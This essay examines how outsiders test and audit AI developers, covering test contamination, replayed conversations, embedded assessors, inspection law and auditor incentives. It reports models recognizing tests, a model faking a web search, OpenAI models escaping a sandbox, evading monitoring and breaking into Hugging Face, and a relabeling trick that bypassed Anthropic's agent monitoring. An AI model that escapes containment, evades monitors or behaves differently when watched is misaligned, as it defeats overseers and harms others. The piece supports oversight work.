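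An evaluator can also ask the developer to agree not to train on test material it receives. This prevents accidental training, for instance when the developer routinely reuses conversation records as training data. The agreement is harder to enforce against a developer that wants a better score, and it may not cover questions the developer writes itself in the style of the test.

The evaluator can check whether the developer kept the agreement. She splits 800 questions at random into two halves, uses one half on this year's model and keeps the other secret. Next year she gives the new model all 800. If its scores are around 70 percent, a lead of 7 points or more on the half the developer has seen is unlikely to be luck. Like other back-checks, this deters cheating only if a bad result has consequences for the developer.

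A model can recognize a test even if the test is secret or covered by an agreement. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 two of OpenAI's unpublished tests, among others, and it classified 98.9 and 99.5 percent of their transcripts as tests, about the same as for public ones. Heidari and colleagues followed two open models through training and found an internal distinction between test and ordinary prompts in the earliest version they examined, before any training to follow instructions, so a promise about particular questions would not remove it.

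### Tests drawn from real use

A hospital inspector can arrive unannounced on an ordinary working day, but an unreleased model is not yet in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues simulated that use with ChatGPT conversations between earlier models and users who let OpenAI use their data. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the release, the same graders checked real conversations with the new model, which showed how accurate the forecasts from the simulated conversations had been. The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

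This method largely solves the problem of models recognizing tests. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and at least 98.9 percent of traditional tests.

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 kinds of misbehavior whose frequency changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts got 7 right. For GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing would change did about as well on average as the simulation, because many of the rates hardly moved. The worst forecast was for a model using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, which was predicted to occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and actually occurred in 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to technical differences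 between the simulation and the live product.

Work that involves editing files and running programs is harder to replay, because the model's actions would affect real systems. For about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI's own staff, the researchers had another model imitate those systems' responses. When the imitating model had access to the original files and records, a third model did no better than chance at telling real sessions from simulated ones.

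Simulations are unlikely to catch very rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million, but it will happen about 10 times if users then hold 100 million. Running the same conversations again adds little, for the same reason that hundreds of scores from one Danish hospital added little. Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that earlier models lacked. Evaluators still need artificial tests for these dangers, even though models can recognize the tests.

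Outsiders also can't easily run this kind of test, because the developer holds the conversations. Williams and colleagues tried it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. That is accurate enough to show roughly which problems are common, and it would let an outsider compare models from different companies. When the developer runs the test, it chooses the conversations and writes the graders' instructions, so the public has to trust its choices.

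### Repeats after release

A model's behavior can change after release. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehavior changed more during the life of one model than between that model and the next. Some of this change probably came from OpenAI's own adjustments, such as changes to the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. Results from a test run before release may therefore poorly reflect how the product behaves a few months later.

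Repeating the test at random times would catch such changes. The timing is random because a developer that knew the date could tighten its filters for the week. The model itself does not prepare between tests. If a developer loosens a safeguard for 30 days of the year, six repeats on random days have a 40 percent chance of falling at least once in that period, and 24 repeats have an 87 percent chance. An AI evaluator can repeat a test 24 times more easily than a hospital inspector can make 24 visits, because much of the evaluator's work consists of running programs. A developer that checks its own traffic can sample every day, which leaves no unmonitored days like the ones when American air pollution rose.

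But repeating a test doesn't stop a model from recognizing it, so a model that behaves well only in tests will pass all 24. Repeating the same questions also gives the developer more chances to collect them. Both problems are smaller if the evaluator uses new conversations modeled on real use for each repeat and sends them through an ordinary customer's account.

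## Inspecting AI developers and holding their auditors to account

An evaluator with an ordinary customer's account can test only what customers can use. Developers also use newer models internally to write code, run experiments and help train later models. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test escaped their closed environment, evaded the company's monitoring and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

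To judge such risks, outsiders have to inspect the company and learn what its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) are allowed to do, who monitors them, and how managers respond to a bad test result. So far developers have seldom needed to prepare for such questions, because they usually decide when outsiders come, what they see and what they may publish.

### What the company controls

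Until recently, outside evaluators often received a model only shortly before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with them. Evaluators needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and had to keep every unreleased model and everything it produced confidential. OpenAI says it checks reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and several evaluators have published after such a check. But a contract like this would also let a company block a report because it was embarrassing, and the public might never find out.

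Other developers' contracts are hard to compare because the public rarely sees them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) wrote that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that relies on non-public information.

Some of this control has loosened. In February and March 2026, METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning. The companies could still withhold non-public information, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* marks where the withheld information mattered to its conclusions.

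### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for how much trust an audit deserves. It has four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. This matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for every developer whose models are within about a year of the best. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the most advanced developers aim for this level soon. At AAL-3, auditors take even less for granted, and at AAL-4 they can rule out any deception serious enough to change their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels technically and organizationally infeasible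 for now, and recommend research and pilot audits to make them feasible.

An AAL-2 audit may work well at a company that wants to know its own faults, as most of the Danish family doctors did. It would probably have failed at Volkswagen, whose staff misled regulators for more than a year. Unannounced visits fit the upper end of the scale best, because they are designed for companies that may be hiding something. But an inspectorate need not wait for AAL-4 to start making them. AAL-4 is infeasible because it requires a guarantee that no serious deception remains, and a surprise visit can catch a lie without providing that guarantee.

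Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire. Developers constantly change their models, software and safeguards, so a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Auditors would list the assumptions behind each conclusion and withdraw the conclusion when one of them stopped being true. They would still periodically do a thorough assessment of slow-moving matters, such as how the company makes safety decisions.

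### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models pose little danger of catastrophe, and it has asked METR to review the reports. These reviews show how an auditor's conclusions depend on what the company lets the auditor see and say.

METR (2026) reviewed a section of the February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR criticized the survey for its small sample and coarse questions. It wrote that, based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion, but it agreed because later tests suggested the model couldn't do such research.

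The next review covered Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from models acting against their developer's intentions was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities, not their training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also concluded, from examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

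In November, METR published two further documents based on much broader access. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found the risk low, but judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove details that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

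The October review, which relied on one document, was published in full, while the assessment with far more access was published without most of its best evidence. An auditor who sees more secrets has more that she cannot publish, so readers have to rely more on her judgment and independence.

### Embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with ongoing, employee-like access to an AI company, usually with a desk in its offices. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue for this arrangement and describe the first two trials.

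In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the system that monitors its AI agents. The system monitored only traffic labeled as coming from Anthropic's coding tool. Changing one setting relabeled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure.

The second trial followed the Hugging Face break-in. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what its models had done. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at some of the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

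In September, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run Anthropic and OpenAI, each promised to give outsiders employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement in October. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact some sensitive information. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access.

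OpenAI's program is larger but more restricted. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups on November 16. Apollo Research has six people there for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026) to find out whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them under control. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor training. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior.

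Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for more access. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that exist only inside the company. The publication rule is a serious limit, because those models are the main reason to put assessors inside a developer. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

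Staff interviews are restricted too. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let assessors from Apollo Research talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Under the same terms, they can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it another way. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

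Apollo Research and Transluce did win the right to explain how such limits affected their findings, and Transluce will list the requests that OpenAI refused. The list gives OpenAI a small reason not to refuse, but only if somebody reads it and cares, since no regulator is in place to act on it.

### Whether constant presence replaces surprise

An embedded assessor stays on site, so the developer can't prepare for her arrival. In the deterrence model, the daily chance of inspection is close to 1 for whatever she can see and zero for whatever she can't. An inspector stationed at the Upper Big Branch mine would still have missed its second set of books unless she knew to ask about it.

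The rule about unapproved employees shows how a company can be warned even when the assessor is already in the building. If OpenAI has to join a conversation before it becomes substantive, the company learns what worries the employee and what the assessor is about to look into. A company can learn almost as much by logging which files an assessor opens, and Charnock and colleagues recommend such logs to protect secrets. One remedy would be to keep the logs from the teams the assessor is checking.

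Auditors can also be too close to the companies they audit. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time.

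The evidence from factory audits and Australian nursing homes suggests that familiarity is a real but modest problem, and in the factories inexperience was a bigger one. METR's reviews have also been blunter than one would expect from a captured auditor, and it made its most useful discovery at Anthropic after spending three weeks learning how the company's systems worked. Gyges's point about power is harder to answer. Amodei compared the new assessors to bank examiners, but bank examiners work for a regulator, and a bank cannot dismiss them.

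Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments, timed by the evaluator, as one option for timing, but recommend continuous assessment with public reports at least every quarter. The two are easy to combine. An embedded team could learn the systems over several months and then, on days it chose itself, ask for a particular week's records or to speak to a particular employee without explaining why. An organization could also rotate team members, with each handing over to someone equally experienced after a year or so.

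### Legal powers to inspect

All these arrangements are voluntary, but Article 14 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance already lets the national authorities that police product safety carry out unannounced on-site inspections, obtain samples under a cover identity, and take those samples apart to look for violations. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, applies that regulation to AI systems. Its Article 74 lets authorities use these powers remotely when they enforce the rules on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

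These powers are of limited use for now. The market-surveillance part of the AI Act began to apply on August 2, 2026, so authorities can use it against practices the Act bans outright. But the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and for AI built into products with their own safety rules to August 2, 2028. Until December 2027, an inspector who makes an unannounced visit to the maker of a hiring tool has few rules to check the tool against.

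A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and evaluate these models itself or through independent experts. It can restrict a model or take it off the market, and it can fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A provider that refuses access to its model also risks a fine. Under Article 92, however, the Commission has to request access, give its reasons and set a deadline. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests. The inspection is therefore announced, and a provider could use the time to tighten its safeguards.

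There may be a way around that when one company makes both a model and the product built on it. In that case, the Act as adopted in 2024 gave the Commission's AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over the product. On paper, those powers include unannounced visits and purchases under a cover identity. But officials can enter premises only within the EU, and the most advanced American developers do much of their work in California. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which may put models used only inside the company outside these powers.

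American law relies more on reports and audits. California's SB 53 makes large developers send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. It also protects certain employees who report dangers, but it gives officials no right to enter developers' premises. Illinois's SB 315 makes large developers hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law, much as the Gujarat plants once hired their own auditors.

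Congress has not passed a comparable law. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their most advanced systems to a testing program at the Department of Energy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) assesses a leaked bill that Anthropic drafted as a variation on another proposal, the Frontier Act. He considered it stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state legislation.

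The White House has chosen voluntary commitments. In September 2026, developers signed its Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. On December 3, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. A company that can choose its own auditor and has only weeks to find one has little reason to look for a strict one.

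### A surprise visit to a developer

If an inspectorate had the right to make unannounced visits to the six companies that agreed to that deadline, a team making one visit a week would reach each company eight or nine times a year, far more often than OSHA reaches a typical workplace. With so few companies, even a small inspectorate could make the daily risk of a visit high enough to matter.

Inspectors would arrive at reception without notice. For the most sensitive rooms, they might allow a two-hour delay, like the one at enrichment plants. In that time, staff could switch off a troublesome agent, cut back its permissions or brief a colleague, but they could not retrain a model. The inspectors would therefore start with records that are hard to change quickly. A developer could also copy its logs every day to storage that nobody can alter, like the "mailbox" at fuel factories.

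#### What the inspectors would sample

Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators draw on infrastructure, staff and documents, so that they can check each against the others. On a one-day visit the inspectors might begin with the company's computing records, because every task an agent carries out uses a computer somewhere. Suppose that the records show 100,000 agent sessions in the past month, and that 2 percent of these left no trace in the monitoring logs. An inspector who picks 150 sessions from the computing records and asks for the matching logs has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gap, since

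1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 0.95

If she picked sessions from the monitoring logs instead, she would never find a gap in coverage, however many she checked. METR found a gap of this kind at Anthropic, where relabeled traffic never reached the monitors.

The inspectors would next examine release decisions. They would choose one or two models released in the past year and ask for the original test results, the drafts of the published safety report and the messages in which managers decided to go ahead. They would look for tests that the company ran but did not report, and for results that changed between drafts. Somebody has to compare a summary with the raw data to find an error like Anthropic's miscounted survey answer.

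The inspectors would also draw names at random from the staff directory and interview each person without a manager in the room. Charnock and colleagues expect staff to know about practices and gaps that no document records. An employee chosen at random can talk to inspectors without looking like an informer, which matters in a company where speaking up could hurt a career, as it could at Upper Big Branch.

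Finally, the inspectors could test the safeguards directly, for example by having an agent try something forbidden but harmless and measuring how long the company takes to react. Charnock and colleagues warn that such tests can set off false alarms and disrupt real work, and suggest that developers tag the evaluators' traffic so that staff can filter out the alerts. But if the staff who respond to alerts can see the tag, they know it is a test, and the inspectors learn little about how they normally respond. It would be better if only one senior person could read the tag, just as only one employee at each New Jersey practice knew about the actors.

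#### How the company would protect its secrets

Developers reasonably fear leaks. Inspectors might learn how a developer trains its models, and a thief who obtained a model could strip out its safeguards. Managed access, which the IAEA uses at nuclear sites, offers a starting point, and Charnock and colleagues collect further methods from other fields. European bank inspectors work in a lockable room with read-only access to the bank's systems. In American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on secured computers and take no copies away. An AI developer could similarly have inspectors use its laptops under escort, and screen their notes before they leave the building.

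Sampling also protects secrets. A few training exercises, drawn at random, would show an inspector whether the company rewards its models for cheating, but would be of little use to a competitor, who would need them in bulk. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarize material too sensitive to share directly, although someone would then have to check that AI.

Inspectors also remember what they learn about a developer. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. A similar rule could stop AI inspectors from going straight to work for a rival of a developer they inspected, though the developer's own employees may be free to do so.

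A surprise visit of this kind would miss computing that the company kept off its records and decisions that managers made only in conversation. Inspectors who had never seen the company's systems would also spend much of the day learning how to navigate them. An embedded team could supply that knowledge, as long as its members didn't choose the date or reveal it to the company's staff.

### Covert tests through ordinary accounts

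After a release, customers may get a different system from the one evaluators tested. The developer might loosen a filter after complaints, switch to a cheaper version of the model when demand is high, or give different customers different versions as an experiment.

In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin bought access to four of Meta's open Llama models from commercial suppliers and compared the answers with those of the original models. At 11 of the 31 services they tested, the answers differed by more than chance would explain, and customers had no easy way to know this. The suppliers, not Meta, ran these copies, and a supplier can have innocent reasons to change a model, such as compressing it to run faster.

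A covert test of a developer's own product would work in a similar way. Suppose evaluators sent 400 harmful requests to a model before its release, and its safeguards blocked 95 percent of them. A month later, they open accounts as ordinary customers, send 400 requests of the same kind and find that the safeguards block 85 percent. Luck would almost never produce a gap that large. A fall to 93 percent could easily be luck, and the evaluators would need several thousand requests to be reasonably sure the drop was real.

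The accounts have to look ordinary. A developer that recognized the evaluators' payment cards, internet addresses or style of question could apply stricter safeguards to those accounts, much as Volkswagen's cars reduced their emissions when they detected a test. Evaluators could spread the requests over many accounts in different countries, mix them with everyday questions and reword them each time. Even if the company doesn't recognize the customer, the model may still recognize a request as a test.

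Developers also ban accounts that send harmful requests. A ban after five dangerous questions is partly a test result, because it shows that the safeguards work. But it also ends the test early, and it may expose the evaluators to a legal claim for breaking the terms of service.

### Who chooses and pays the auditors

In 2025, OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors in money or free use of its models. Some declined, and OpenAI wrote that no payment depended on the results. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the company they evaluate and to avoid depending on it financially or operationally.

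An evaluator that refuses a fee still depends on the developer for access. Access may matter more than money to an organization like METR, since its reputation and its research both depend on seeing what others cannot. If an evaluator publishes a harsh report, the developer may give the next pilot to someone else. A commercial evaluator may have even more to lose. According to press reports that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work.

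Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms, so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. One is a common fund like the one that paid the Gujarat auditors. A levy on AI developers could supply the money, much as fees from listed companies pay for the PCAOB. Random assignment, which Gujarat also used, would be harder in AI because few organizations can do the work, and choosing at random among, say, four candidates who all know the companies well would achieve little. Back-checks look easier. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the first team's tests on the same version of the model, provided that the developer keeps it. Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

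Someone other than the developer could also be the customer for an audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the AI they buy for uses such as defense and health, and that insurers make clear whether their policies cover harm from AI. An insurer that will have to pay for a disaster wants an accurate report more than a reassuring one. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors," modeled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would need the right to repeat some of the tests, because if it only read the auditors' files, it would miss the same things the PCAOB does.

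*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published principles for assessors include giving the company time to fix problems before publishing them. That makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use. But the assessors' report should still describe what they first found, or readers will learn about the repaired safeguard without learning that it had been broken.

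### Liability for AI auditors

The law could also make AI auditors liable when a careless audit leads to harm. The argument for this is the same as in finance, but liability is difficult to apply to AI, mainly because the auditors are small and the losses could be very large.

Suppose a nonprofit auditor has $10 million, including its insurance. For $500,000 it could run extra checks that would cut its chance of missing a dangerous fault by one percentage point. If the fault would cause $1 billion of harm, the checks would prevent $10 million of harm on average. But the auditor can't lose more than its $10 million, so even if victims always sued and won, the checks would save it only $100,000 on average, and it would skip them. Raising the damages that courts could award wouldn't change that decision, but it might persuade nonprofits to stop auditing and leave the work to firms that care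 less about getting it right.

Liability would work better for smaller and more definite claims. A court could decide whether an auditor ran the 400 requests she reported, or whether she overlooked a gap in the logs that a competent auditor would have checked. It would struggle to judge a statement like METR's that catastrophic risk was low but the evidence for this was inadequate. The threat of a ban, by contrast, would hurt a nonprofit as much as a large firm.

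Compulsory insurance for auditors would be hard to price, because the field has almost no record of claims. Regulators could instead require the developer, which has far more money, to carry the insurance. The insurer would then have its own reason to choose a good auditor.

### Safe harbors

A legal safe harbor protects people from being sued or punished for an activity as long as they follow certain rules. AI evaluators want one because testing often looks like misuse. An evaluator who opens an account under another name and asks a chatbot for help with a cyberattack has probably broken the terms of service, and in the United States may also worry about computer fraud laws. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety researchers or suspend their accounts.

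Developers object that anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be a researcher. To answer this objection, an evaluator could give an independent body a sealed list of her accounts and a plan of the tests before she starts. If the developer banned an account or threatened to sue, the body would open the list. The test would stay covert, and a criminal who claimed to be a researcher would have no sealed list.

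Companies may need some protection too. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a breach of its systems, and Charnock and colleagues expect AI developers to worry about similar orders. As long as embedded assessment is voluntary, a developer that lets assessors in is at a disadvantage to one that refuses, because it creates evidence that others could use against it. Requiring assessments of every large developer would remove that disadvantage.

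Some proposals go further and reward the developer for passing. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would give developers certified by approved private bodies a defense against some injury lawsuits. This would make certificates more valuable and increase the pressure on certifiers to grant them. The women with PIP implants could recover little from the manufacturer, which was certified but bankrupt. Under a rule like this, certification could block a claim even against a developer with plenty of money.

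Brundage and colleagues want safe harbors that protect good-faith research and auditing without leaving a gap in liability, and they would limit this protection to auditors who follow established good practice. A safe harbor could protect the act of testing but leave auditors accountable for what they report. An evaluator could then open accounts under a false name without fear of a lawsuit, but would still be accountable for reporting tests she never ran.
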